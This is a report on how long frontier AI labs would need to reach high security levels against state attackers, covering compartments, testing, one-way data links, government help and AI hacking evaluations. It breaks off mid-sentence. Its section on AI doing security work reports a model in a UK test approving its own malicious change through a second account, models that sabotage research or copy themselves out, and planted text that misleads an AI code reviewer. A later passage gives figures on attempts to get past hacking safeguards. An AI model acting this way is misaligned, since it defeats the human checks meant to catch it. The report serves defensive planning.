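The last two levels also change how people do research. AI researchers often combine an idea about data with another about training or chips, and under the strictest rules one person might not be allowed to know both. Thiergart thinks that compartments as strict as those in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that labs could persuade their best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. Of the 20 experts, some with a background in ordinary computer security doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought they were essential for resisting states.

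The experts generally agreed that strict measures would improve security and hold back research. They disagreed more about whether the added security was worth the lost research than about these facts. A lab therefore can't settle the matter by collecting more technical evidence, and has to decide how much research it is willing to lose.

Compartments also need constant revision. If methods keep improving at the historical rate, the computing power needed for a given result falls over three years by a factor of

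$$2^{36/8} \approx 23$$

After three years of preparing for ISL5, a lab would have quite different ideas to protect from those it started with. For each new discovery, someone who knows the research has to decide which compartment it belongs in and who has to leave the project.

A lab can avoid much of this if it is protecting only its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that chooses SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That would be reasonable if the lab worries about a thief running its model, but not if it worries about a rival state with plenty of chips and engineers, which could use a stolen method to build its own model and every later one.

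### Attacking the defences, repairing them and attacking again

A lab can test its protections by paying people to break them. Commercial testers are easy to hire, and several teams can work on different layers at once, but Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce a state's most advanced techniques. He wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished flaws, physical break-ins, deception and the logins of real employees. Labs would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. A lab can't buy such a test, because the government has to agree to provide it.

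Because every repair needs a fresh test, more testers shorten each round without removing the need for another. Suppose that a lab wants two clean exercises in a row before it relies on its defences, and that each exercise has a chance $q$ of finding nothing serious. The average number of exercises it needs is

$$E = \frac{q^{-2} - 1}{1 - q}$$

If each exercise has a 50 per cent chance of being clean, the lab needs six on average, which takes a year and a half at one per quarter. If the chance is 80 per cent, it needs fewer than three, or about eight months. In practice the chance should rise with each repair, though repairs can also introduce new flaws. Good engineers who fix the causes of failures will save the lab more time than extra testers will.

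Dividing the lab into compartments multiplies this work. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want each compartment independently assessed, with a simulated attack on its barriers. A lab with enough money can have all the compartments tested in parallel, but only after the researchers have moved in, because testing an empty compartment wouldn't reveal the shortcuts that people invent under pressure.

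### Why months without an alarm prove little

A lab can save time by switching on its protections and waiting to see whether anyone breaks in only if it would notice a break-in. Mandiant, the Google company that investigates intrusions, found that intruders in its cases went undetected for a median of 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Much of the drop comes from criminals who reveal themselves by encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom.

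Spies can keep their access to a network hidden for years. In September 2025 Google reported that suspected Chinese hackers had gone undetected for an average of 393 days after breaking into American technology companies and law firms. In February 2024 CISA and other US agencies reported that a different Chinese group had kept access to some infrastructure operators for at least five years. Both figures leave out the most successful intrusions, which nobody has found.

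The difference matters when a lab interprets a quiet period. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a spy is already inside when the lab starts counting, and $T$ the average time that such a spy stays hidden. If the risk of discovery is constant, the chance that he is there after $t$ days without an alarm is

$$P = \frac{\pi e^{-t/T}}{\pi e^{-t/T} + 1 - \pi}$$

If there is a 30 per cent chance that an intruder is in the network, and such intruders go undetected for an average of 393 days, six months without any sign of one reduces the chance only to 21 per cent. After two years it is still about 6 per cent. Six months would be enough to practically rule out a criminal, who typically gives himself away within a couple of weeks.

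A lab can pay to shorten $T$ by keeping more detailed logs, setting up decoy files and hiring people to search for intruders without waiting for an alarm. It can also make a long stay less useful to a thief by limiting how much he can copy. Under RAND's SL4 ceiling of 5 per cent a year, a hidden thief who used the whole allowance would need five years to copy a quarter of the weights. If he first compressed them from 16 bits each to 4, he could copy that quarter in about 15 months, only two months longer than the average stay of the hackers Google described.

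## How far can the schedule be shortened?

A lab can shorten the schedule most by doing jobs at the same time, since many of them don't depend on one another. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a lab must do seven jobs to reach SL5.

| Job | Months | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Find all copies of the weights and centralise them | 6 | At once |
| Harden the interfaces to the weights | 9 | When the weights are centralised |
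| Design a secure site | 9 | At once |
| Build the site | 18 | When the design is finished |
| Obtain suitable hardware | 24 | At once |
| Vet staff | 12 | At once |
| Test everything | 9 | When all the other jobs are finished |

One after another, the jobs take 87 months. If the lab starts each job as early as it can, the total is

$$\max(6+9,\; 9+18,\; 24,\; 12) + 9 = 36$$

The critical path runs through design, construction and testing. The other jobs have slack. The interfaces are ready a year before the site is, and the hardware could arrive three months late without causing a delay.

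| Change to the plan | What testing has to wait for | Total in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | The site, 27 months | 36 |
| Halve the work on weights, interfaces and vetting | The site, 27 months | 36 |
| Get hardware in 6 months | The site, 27 months | 36 |
| Halve construction | The hardware, 24 months | 33 |
| Halve construction and get hardware in 6 months | The site, 18 months | 27 |

Halving construction time saves only three months, because the hardware then becomes the constraint. Getting the hardware sooner saves nothing by itself, but it saves six months once construction is faster. After both changes, the work on weights and interfaces would finish only three months before the site, so any further saving of more than three months would require speeding up that work too.

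Testing comes after everything else, so each month saved there shortens the total by a month. The lab could test the interfaces while the builders are still at work. If that moved four of the nine months of testing forward, the total would fall from 36 months to 32. Only tests of the complete system, with people working in it, have to wait until the end.

A parallel plan is less certain than its total length suggests. If the site and the hardware each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready by month 27, testing, which needs both, has only a 49 per cent chance of starting on time. The lab also has to commit itself before it knows the details. If the chips need more cooling than the architects assumed, for example, some of the design has to be redone.

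### Starting the slow steps early

RAND advises starting the slowest measures of the higher levels alongside the lower ones. In this example, a lab that centralised its weights and hardened its interfaces before it began designing a site would need 51 months. Starting the design on the first day would save 15 months.

The first steps of the slow work, such as architects' drawings, a survey of possible sites and talks with chip makers, also cost little compared with a building, and a lab can stop after any of them. In its 2024 report, RAND called for investments "starting today", well beyond what labs would make by default, if AI systems were to become much more capable within a few years.

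The calculation assumes that each job has its own staff. If the engineers who know where the weights are must finish the inventory before they can advise the architects, the design starts six months late and the total rises to 42 months. Anthropic ran into this problem when it postponed its study of an extremely secure research environment. A lab can recruit a separate team, but the new staff need time to learn its systems.

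Starting early also increases the risk that a lab builds the wrong thing. Its research software may be quite different by the time the site opens, so early work should focus on things that change slowly, such as walls and power.

### What must be ready for a six-month activation

The SL5 Task Force's plan, optionality, goes further than starting early. The lab keeps working under looser rules until it decides to activate SL5, which must then take no more than six months. In the invented example, testing alone takes nine months, so the lab would need to finish the building, hardware and vetting, and at least three months of the testing, before the decision.

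The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues indicates what has to exist on that day:

- a shielded site with its guards, alarms and power supply
- installed and inspected chips with the necessary security features
- the sealed network and the enclaves inside it, with physical limits on outgoing data
- training and research software that already works under the enclave's rules, which allow only tested and signed code
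- a staging area for screening outside data
- enough vetted people to run it all

The draft's staffing rules sort employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each step. Vetting ranges from baseline checks to interviews with the candidate and references, whose accounts the lab verifies. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a SenL-5 escort. At least one SenL-5 custodian must also help approve any operation on the weights.

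A site with two SenL-5 holders on duty around the clock needs

$$\frac{2 \times 168}{40} = 8.4$$

full-time people per site, or about ten after holidays and illness, before anyone is free to escort a technician. That is a small group, but it can't be assembled during the activation. If the lab decided that it needed government clearances for these people, the average wait of 243 days would outlast the six months.

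During the six months, the lab would move its protected models into the enclaves, delete all other copies, cut the outside connections and move its researchers to the new way of working. It would also run final test exercises, and at one a quarter there is time for two. If the lab requires two clean exercises in a row and each has a 50 per cent chance of being clean, it has a one-in-four chance of finishing on schedule. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the lab's chance is still only 64 per cent. To rely on the six months, a lab therefore has to rehearse, for example by running a less valuable project inside the enclave for a year beforehand. The rehearsal takes up chips and researchers that the lab could use elsewhere.

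The plan is attractive because it postpones the loss of productivity. If isolation slows research by a fifth, a lab that was 30 months early in adopting SL5 would lose six months of research, while a lab that had only prepared for it would lose little. Nevo likewise argues in his proposal for IFP that optionality does not "in and of itself" slow AI progress.

The plan fails if the lab decides too late, because a thief who copies the model a week before activation has it for good. Thiergart and colleagues leave it to each organisation to set the capability thresholds above which a model needs SL5, so the people who decide when to activate are the same people who will lose research time when they do. A written trigger, agreed well in advance, would reduce the temptation to wait, but the lab could still rewrite it.

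Advance preparations also lose value while they sit unused. Chips go out of date, a hall designed for one generation of racks may not suit the next, and vetted employees leave. The lab has to keep renewing the preparations, perhaps for years, and paying for an empty shielded building may be hard to justify.

### A site that only runs a finished model

A lab can also shorten the schedule by protecting less. RAND bases its August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre on strict partitioning, one-way data links and formal methods.

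Partitioning divides the system into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one of them doesn't gain the others. The one-way links, called data diodes, connect compartments in a single direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it carry data backwards. In a site of this kind, a question could travel as follows:

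1. The question arrives in an intake compartment, which rejects anything that isn't in the permitted format.
2. It passes through a diode into the compartment that holds the weights, where the model computes an answer.
3. The answer leaves through a different diode into an output compartment, which restricts how much can go out.
4. The output compartment passes the answer to the user and has no way of sending a request back to the weights.

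Over a diode's one-way link, the receiver can't confirm what it has received or ask for missing pieces again, so the sender has to repeat data or add enough extra information for the receiver to repair errors. Diodes also don't check what passes through them. A compromised program could hide pieces of the weights in its answers, so the site still needs a limit on output.

Formal methods are ways to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. RAND wants them for the most critical components and for the protocols by which compartments exchange data. The proofs take a lot of labor. When researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, it had about 8,700 lines of code. The proof specific to it took around 11 person-years, or one person-year for roughly 800 lines. At that rate,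 a team of 50 could verify about 40,000 lines a year. Leading AI labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to IFP, and a billion lines would take more than a million person-years.

The design therefore has to leave out almost everything. RAND describes a "concept-to-circuit" method that works from the purpose of the site down to its electronics and includes only the features that this purpose needs. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how such a process can work, using STPA, a safety-engineering method that starts with the losses to prevent and identifies which behaviour of the system could cause them. Comer and Young listed every step the data centre would perform, cut as many steps and features as they could, set rules for whatever controlled the remaining ones, and then repeated the process.

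They ended up with a site that tolerates delays and runs intermittently, with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly any people. They liken it to a factory. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". They also claim that agreeing on strategy first lets executives settle in two days what might otherwise take two months. This claim comes from people who practise the method, and the time saved would shorten a lab's schedule only if design work is on the critical path. They concede that the method needs subject experts and a skilled facilitator.

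Existing technology is enough for such a site because the site's needs are simple. Power plants and armed forces have used data diodes for many years. A finished model doesn't change, so its software can stay the same for months, and nobody has to write experimental code next to the weights. Walls, guards and diodes can also make up for some of the weaknesses of current chips.

The site can be small as well. One of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model many times over. RAND's tentative SL4 limit on output, which also applies at SL5, would let such a model send out only some 400 tokens a second, far fewer than a rack can produce. Extra racks would be useful mainly for reasoning that stays inside the site. A few racks don't need a new power station, which removes one of the longest waits in building a data centre. In the invented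 example, that matters more than the hardware, because chips that arrive in six months don't shorten the schedule if the building still takes 18.

The design excludes most of what a lab does, including training, fine-tuning and studying the model's inner workings. New versions of the model must enter under the same restrictions as every other delivery. The kind of intermittent site that Comer and Young describe would serve customers who expect an answer in seconds badly, along with some emergency services, although RAND recommends its own design for emergency response.

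A sealed inference site also leaves out the Task Force's main use case. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from doing AI research inside the lab, more than from serving customers. The site could run a model that thinks up experiments, but its fixed software would prevent it from running them, because they involve training other models and running new code. A lab would finish this site sooner but would still have to protect its research systems.

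A narrower scope at least makes the rules easier to write. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its study of security standards to training sites with one owner and one tenant, and says the problem becomes "fractal" as other designs and functions are added.

### Tolerating small leaks

Another way to save time is to tolerate small leaks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that defences allowed to leak a few kilobits a second are quicker to install widely and much cheaper. The proposal concerns data centres whose operator might be hiding equipment from inspectors, but such a low leak rate would also slow theft. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years.

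If the lab follows RAND's advice and treats the model as ten times smaller than it is, the three years shrink to about four months. A one-terabyte model would still take about five years to leak on the same cautious assumption, so the approach works best for the largest models. It doesn't protect encryption keys, because a 256-bit key would leak in a twentieth of a second, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights would need nothing else. Research ideas are also small enough to leak. A lab could therefore use this approach to retrofit an existing hall against the theft of weights, if it keeps its keys somewhere better protected.

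### Pilot and emergency sites

In a plan written for IFP, Nevo proposes starting with small inference-only sites. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would fund or run these pilots to test individual SL5 components, train staff and solve design problems before anyone builds at full size. The pilots would also run sensitive work for government clients.

A pilot makes the large site less risky to build but may delay its completion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot takes 12 months and that a mistake in the large site would add 18 months of rebuilding. If the pilot catches every such mistake, it saves time on average only when the chance of a mistake is above two in three. Below that, it mainly saves money. A lab can recover some of the delay by designing the large site during the pilot and leaving open the parts that the pilot is meant to settle.

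Using the pilots as emergency shelters, as Nevo also wants, would be the fastest upgrade anyone has proposed, since a lab could carry a finished model to an existing site on encrypted disks within days. But someone would have to keep space free there or be ready to displace the government clients. The lab would also have to delete its own copies of the model and stop using it for most of its research, just after discovering how capable it was.

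The government would own the full-size sites, and private partners would help run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. A lab might hesitate to put its most valuable product in a building it doesn't own. RAND defined SL4 and SL5 with foreign states in mind, so neither level offers any assurance against the government that owns the site.

### What help the US government offers

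As of late 2026, government help consists mostly of rules, guidance and studies. The most direct help is in the defence law for fiscal 2026, which has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI contractors that gives priority to the most capable systems. The framework's strictest tier must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's term for computers that handle intelligence and military operations.

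The framework could create the outside demand for high security that labs have lacked, but it would apply only to contractors. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* notes that the framework must extend or add to existing schemes, including CMMC. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026, so a lab may receive new requirements long before anyone checks whether it meets them.

Under Section 6601 of the U.S. *FY2026 NDAA*, the NSA publishes guidance on protecting AI against hostile states. Its director may also work with companies that volunteer and provide computing resources for the purpose. This could give labs expertise they can't hire, but the law lets the director decide how much to cooperate. NIST's July draft on data centres starts from supercomputer security. It responds to the request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data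 centres, according to an August 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley. A final standard would spare architects some guesswork, but the draft's basic recommendations don't determine the floor plan of an SL5 site.

Other measures are further from helping a lab build anything:

- The defence law creates a steering committee on the future of AI, which will study how fast advanced AI is developing and report to Congress, as ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes.
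- A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *H.R. 3919* would order a security "playbook" for advanced AI. It would identify any security levels that need substantial government involvement and analyse a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure environment.
- An amendment put before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would order an assessment of a central, highly secure, government-led project to develop human-level AI, as well as strategies for protecting weights.
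- S. 4656, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would count the theft of weights from the Pentagon's suppliers of frontier models as a "covered incident".
- The White House completed a voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. It covers the testing of models.

None of this resembles the two-to-three-year programme that Nevo proposed, which included construction costing tens of billions of dollars. The studies could lead to such a programme, but a lab can't base its schedule on that possibility.

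The help that would save a lab the most time is help it can't buy. Nevo wants the government to license its tamper-resistant hardware technology, some of which it hasn't shared, so that chip makers could adopt tested designs instead of inventing their own. He also wants faster security clearances for key people in the industry and NSA help in auditing the labs' software. For new hardware, he asks for research that reaches at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9. At level 5, a component has worked in a realistic test environment, but developers still have to build a full prototype, prove it in use and get it into production. A successful research programme could therefore end years before a lab could buy the result.

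A lab that accepted government help would lose some of its independence. Classified technology comes with rules about who may see it, and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. Agencies that audit a lab's code learn where its weaknesses are. Government help may also fail to speed up the work, since the Pentagon's own security programmes have regularly missed their deadlines.

### AI systems that do security work

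AI models can search a lab's code for flaws, write and test fixes, and rewrite old programs in safer programming languages. Nevo suggests that IFP's readers look to TRACTOR, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. TRACTOR aims to translate software from C, a language in which memory errors are common, into Rust, which prevents most of them.

Writing proofs may be the most promising use of AI models. A small program can check a formal proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. If models cut the work per proof to a tenth, the team of 50 could verify 400,000 lines a year and designers could keep more features. People would still have to write the specification, and a proof about software can't rule out a bribed guard or a signal leaking from a cable.

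In the invented example, AI could shorten the schedule only by speeding up testing. Even if models hardened the interfaces in a week, the total would still be 36 months, because the lab would be waiting for the building. If half of the nine months of testing were spent finding and repairing software flaws, and models did that part ten times faster, the lab would finish about four months earlier.

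Checking the results can use up some of those months. If a model finds 10,000 suspected flaws and an engineer needs two hours to examine each, checking them all takes ten person-years of expert time. Nevo points out that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination before using them on critical systems. A lab that skipped these steps could break its own training runs.

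An attacker can also target the AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain text written to mislead a model that reviews or hardens it, and that an attacker could tamper with software and training data together. The model might then approve the flaw it was supposed to find. Screening the code first only partly helps, because it has the same weakness as screening training data.

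The AI reviewer may itself misbehave. The SL5 draft treats a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as an insider threat, but leaves measures specific to models for a later version. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a model used a second account to approve its own malicious change. A lab that lets models rewrite its defences therefore needs independent checks, such as proof checkers, reviewers from a different developer and human approval for the most sensitive code. Each check uses up some of the time that the models save.

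### Slowing development to gain time

A lab could also delay its next model until its defences are ready. This postpones when the lab needs the building and the chips, but it doesn't shorten the work, because they arrive no sooner. A delay also makes the retrofit easier, because engineers can change systems that nobody is using and the design doesn't have to keep up with new research software. Pauses as short as those in the summer of 2026 make little difference to a three-year schedule.

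The cost depends on how far ahead the lab is. If a lab leads its nearest rival by $L$ months and slows to a fraction $r$ of the rival's pace, its lead lasts

$$t = \frac{L}{1-r}$$

months. A six-month lead lasts six months if the lab stops altogether, a year at half speed and 30 months at four-fifths of the rival's speed. No lab with a lead of that size could halt for the whole 36 months of the example without falling far behind. It could, however, halt for a six-month activation. Preparation thus makes a pause affordable, and a pause gives the lab time to activate SL5 before it trains the model that needs it.

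A lab's existing weights stay exposed during a pause, and the lab may be wrong about its lead. If a rival overtakes it, the world's most valuable model will be protected by the rival's defences, which may be weaker. The Task Force says its work on SL5 accounts for this competitive pressure.

An agreement among the leading labs would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, provided that each could check that the others were complying. It would also have to include foreign developers, or the labs would give the states they are trying to keep out time to catch up. A state without a comparable model would still have a strong reason to steal one during the pause.

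## Will the requirement have risen by the time the work is finished?

Attackers keep improving while a lab builds its defences, even if AI development pauses. The hypothetical 36-month programme, begun at the end of 2026, would finish at the end of 2029 with defences chosen for the attackers of 2026. RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker can do date from 2024. If AI strengthens attackers in the meantime, a lab could complete everything on its SL4 list and still stop only the attackers that SL3 once stopped.

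### How AI could move an attacker up a category

AI agents mainly change three of the things that separate RAND's attacker categories: people, time and money. A criminal syndicate (OC3) with ten professionals working for four months has 40 person-months of skilled labour, compared with 1,200 for a standard state operation (OC4). To match the state's labour, the syndicate would need agents to do about 97 per cent of the work.

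AI agents can't supply legal cover, intercepted communications or a trained spy who applies for a job at the lab. *SoK* (2026), a study of risks to critical infrastructure, finds that AI lowers the expertise needed for reconnaissance, phishing and parts of exploit development, but that attackers still need access to the target and good judgement. A criminal syndicate with good AI agents would therefore resemble a state in its hacking but would still lack a state's means of spying.

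The lower categories may shift as well. SL2 protects against opportunists who don't pick a particular target, partly because tailoring an attack to one victim takes effort. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents will make tailoring easy, since they can read everything on a compromised system and work out what is valuable.

Under RAND's rules, such changes mean extra work for labs. If AI raises a syndicate's chance of succeeding with some method from 15 to 25 per cent, that chance crosses RAND's 20 per cent threshold, and the measure against the method becomes a requirement at SL3 instead of SL4. Labs may also need more layers, since a syndicate whose agents found four usable zero-days could get through both of an SL3 lab's independent layers and have two left.

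Agents have begun to find such flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges with real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium and 39 per cent of the hard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

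### What the UK has measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. It tests each model on self-contained tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

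Removing any single model leaves the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the evidence on long tasks is weak because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed people on just over a third of all tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It keeps the token limit so that results stay comparable, and says that without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length.

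AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

| Range | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, about 20 hours of human work, weak defences, a planted way in | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, a later version in 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An attack aimed at industrial equipment, no defenders | The later Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so |
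| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

Partial results on The Last Ones also improved. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

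Zero Energy is the newest of the three and the most relevant to an AI lab, because it imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the company's office, administrators and researchers had separate login systems. A model started with a computer on the network but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research system's chief administrator.

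The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The $10,000 budget of RAND's lone professional attacker (OC2) would pay for about 60 runs at the newer model's median cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

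### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff defending it, although RAND expects qualified people on call around the clock even at SL2. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that shields stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the test dates for GPT-6.2 Astra as 10 to 13 November. The software updates dated from before September, so they were at least ten weeks old. A lab that met SL2's limit of 21 days would have had newer ones.

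A setup error also made the task easier. The models could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. They began from "a position of assumed compromise", according to a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI will test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

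The target was also much smaller than a model's weights. The scrambled password is 16 bytes long, while weights can run to terabytes. Under RAND's example limit on outgoing data, the password would get out at once, but a one-terabyte model would take centuries. So as models get better at hacking, physical limits on outgoing data lose less of their value than software defences do.

Other omissions make the models look weaker than they are. AISI didn't measure how much they could help a skilled human, and it calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It also tested them without the safeguards that customers face, which overstates the danger from an ordinary criminal with an OpenAI account, but not from a state with its own model or stolen weights. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards,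 GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one through, though OpenAI might notice and close the account.

### The case that defenders keep pace

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that the newest models' hacking skills follow a long-standing trend. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He cited an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent in a year. The leading models reached about 80 per cent, and Mythos later reached 93. He also listed previously unknown flaws that AI had found in real software: one in 2024, then 15 in one 2025 project and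 about 20 in another.

This is weaker evidence about hacking than AISI's. SWE-bench measures programming. Near the top of its scale, a few points can hide a large change, since Mythos failed on 7 per cent of the problems, about half the 13 per cent the forecast implied. Different teams found the flaws by different methods, so the counts don't form a measured trend. Meserole also spoke six months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. But even if he is right, a steady trend can be steep, and a lab that expects one has less excuse for planning against the attackers of 2026.

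His stronger argument is that the same skills help defenders, who can find flaws first, write fixes and sort through security alerts. AI labs are unusually well placed to do this because they have their best models before anyone else.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding AI defenders to simulated networks while an AI attacker was at work. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved between 41 and 100 per cent of its goals without defenders and between 0 and 55 per cent with them. In one military scenario, it captured all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. On a company network, the defenders slowed it to a third of its former speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45 per cent.

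Some of the team work for a company that sells security AI, including one of the defending models. That smaller model did well on simple networks, but on the company network it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines there, as many as with no defender. The best results also came from defenders with full control of the machines they protected, and a lab that gave agents that much control would have to protect itself against the agents too.

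### Whether repairs keep up with discoveries

Finding a flaw helps a defender only once someone has installed the repair. Attackers seem to have been faster than defenders even before the 2026 models. Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a repair and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon reported in 2025 that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the exploited flaws in their network-edge devices over a year, and that the median repair took 32 days. These figures cover all kinds of organisations, many of them slower to install repairs than an AI lab.

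RAND's SL2 allows 21 days to fix flaws in production systems. In that time GPT-6.2 Astra could complete 32 runs of median length on Zero Energy, one after another. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A lab can meet that deadline for its own code if it tests and installs fixes automatically. It can't for a chip whose maker has to write the fix, or in an SL5 site's network, where isolation from outsiders means every update must be inspected first.

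### The security dates against the forecasts

The SL5 Task Force's "2028/2029" target could mean any date from the start of 2028 to the end of 2029. The table compares both ends of that range with forecasts of AI capability. A lab that activates SL5 only when it becomes available would be up to six months later than the target date.

| Forecast | Made in | Date | If SL5 is available at the start of 2028 | If at the end of 2029 |
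|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security*: human-level AI possibly in under two years | May 2025 | By May 2027 | 7 months late | 31 months late |
| NCSC: open models that hack about as well as Astra | December 2026 | During 2027 | Up to 12 months late | 2 to 3 years late |
| OpenAI: automated AI researchers | Cited in March 2026 | By 2028 | Just in time | 2 years late |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers: even chance that machines outperform people at every task | Late 2023 | 2047 | 19 years early | 17 years early |

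In December 2026, the first forecast has less than six months left. The survey predates every model discussed here, and its respondents may have shortened their estimates since. They gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so there was a small chance even under this slow forecast that SL5 would come too late.

A slow forecast of human-level AI doesn't imply that the security requirement will rise slowly, because attackers can use a good hacking model long before AI can do everything people do. If the length of hacking tasks doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

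$$2^{t/d}$$

The start of 2028 is 22 months after March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published the SL5 draft. If task length doubles every eight months, as AISI earlier estimated, tasks would be about seven times as long by then. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they would be about 26 times as long. By the end of 2029, the factors would be about 49 and 760. AISI says its curve isn't a prediction, and tests with a 12-hour maximum can't support the largest figure. The projections also depend heavily on AISI's estimate of the doubling time, which it nearly halved within three months.

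### If the models worth stealing already exist

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the top tier of its risk framework. According to OODA Loop, it was the first model the company had rated that high. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating.

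SL5 would arrive 16 to 40 months late, counting from that announcement, whichever forecast of human-level AI is right. If Anthropic's August assessment still holds, no leading lab can yet stop the more capable state attackers, so even SL4 would come too late for Astra's first months. Anyone who stole Astra could also use it, without safeguards, to help steal the next model.

The advantage from stealing one model may not last long. AISI found that openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025, and the NCSC now puts the lag at four to six months. Astra was released in early September, so on the NCSC's estimate open models should match Astra's hacking ability between January and March 2027, well before any lab could have SL5. SL5 would then protect later models, each of which is most worth stealing in its first months.

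The lag is a weak reason to relax. It measures what models can do in tests, and a state might still want a leading model to speed up its own AI research. Meserole also warns that rivals can copy a leading model's abilities, but not its safeguards, by training a cheaper model on its answers. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent this. In *Security*, Thiergart adds that if China catches up, it will have more reason to sabotage American models than to copy them, and a lab that prepared only against theft would then need other defences.

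### Keeping a level once reached

A lab that reaches SL4 loses it again if new machines, new employees or stronger attackers appear faster than it can adapt. Suppose that a lab replaces a share $a$ of its systems each month, and that each new one runs for $w$ months before it has every protection. The share of systems without full protection settles at
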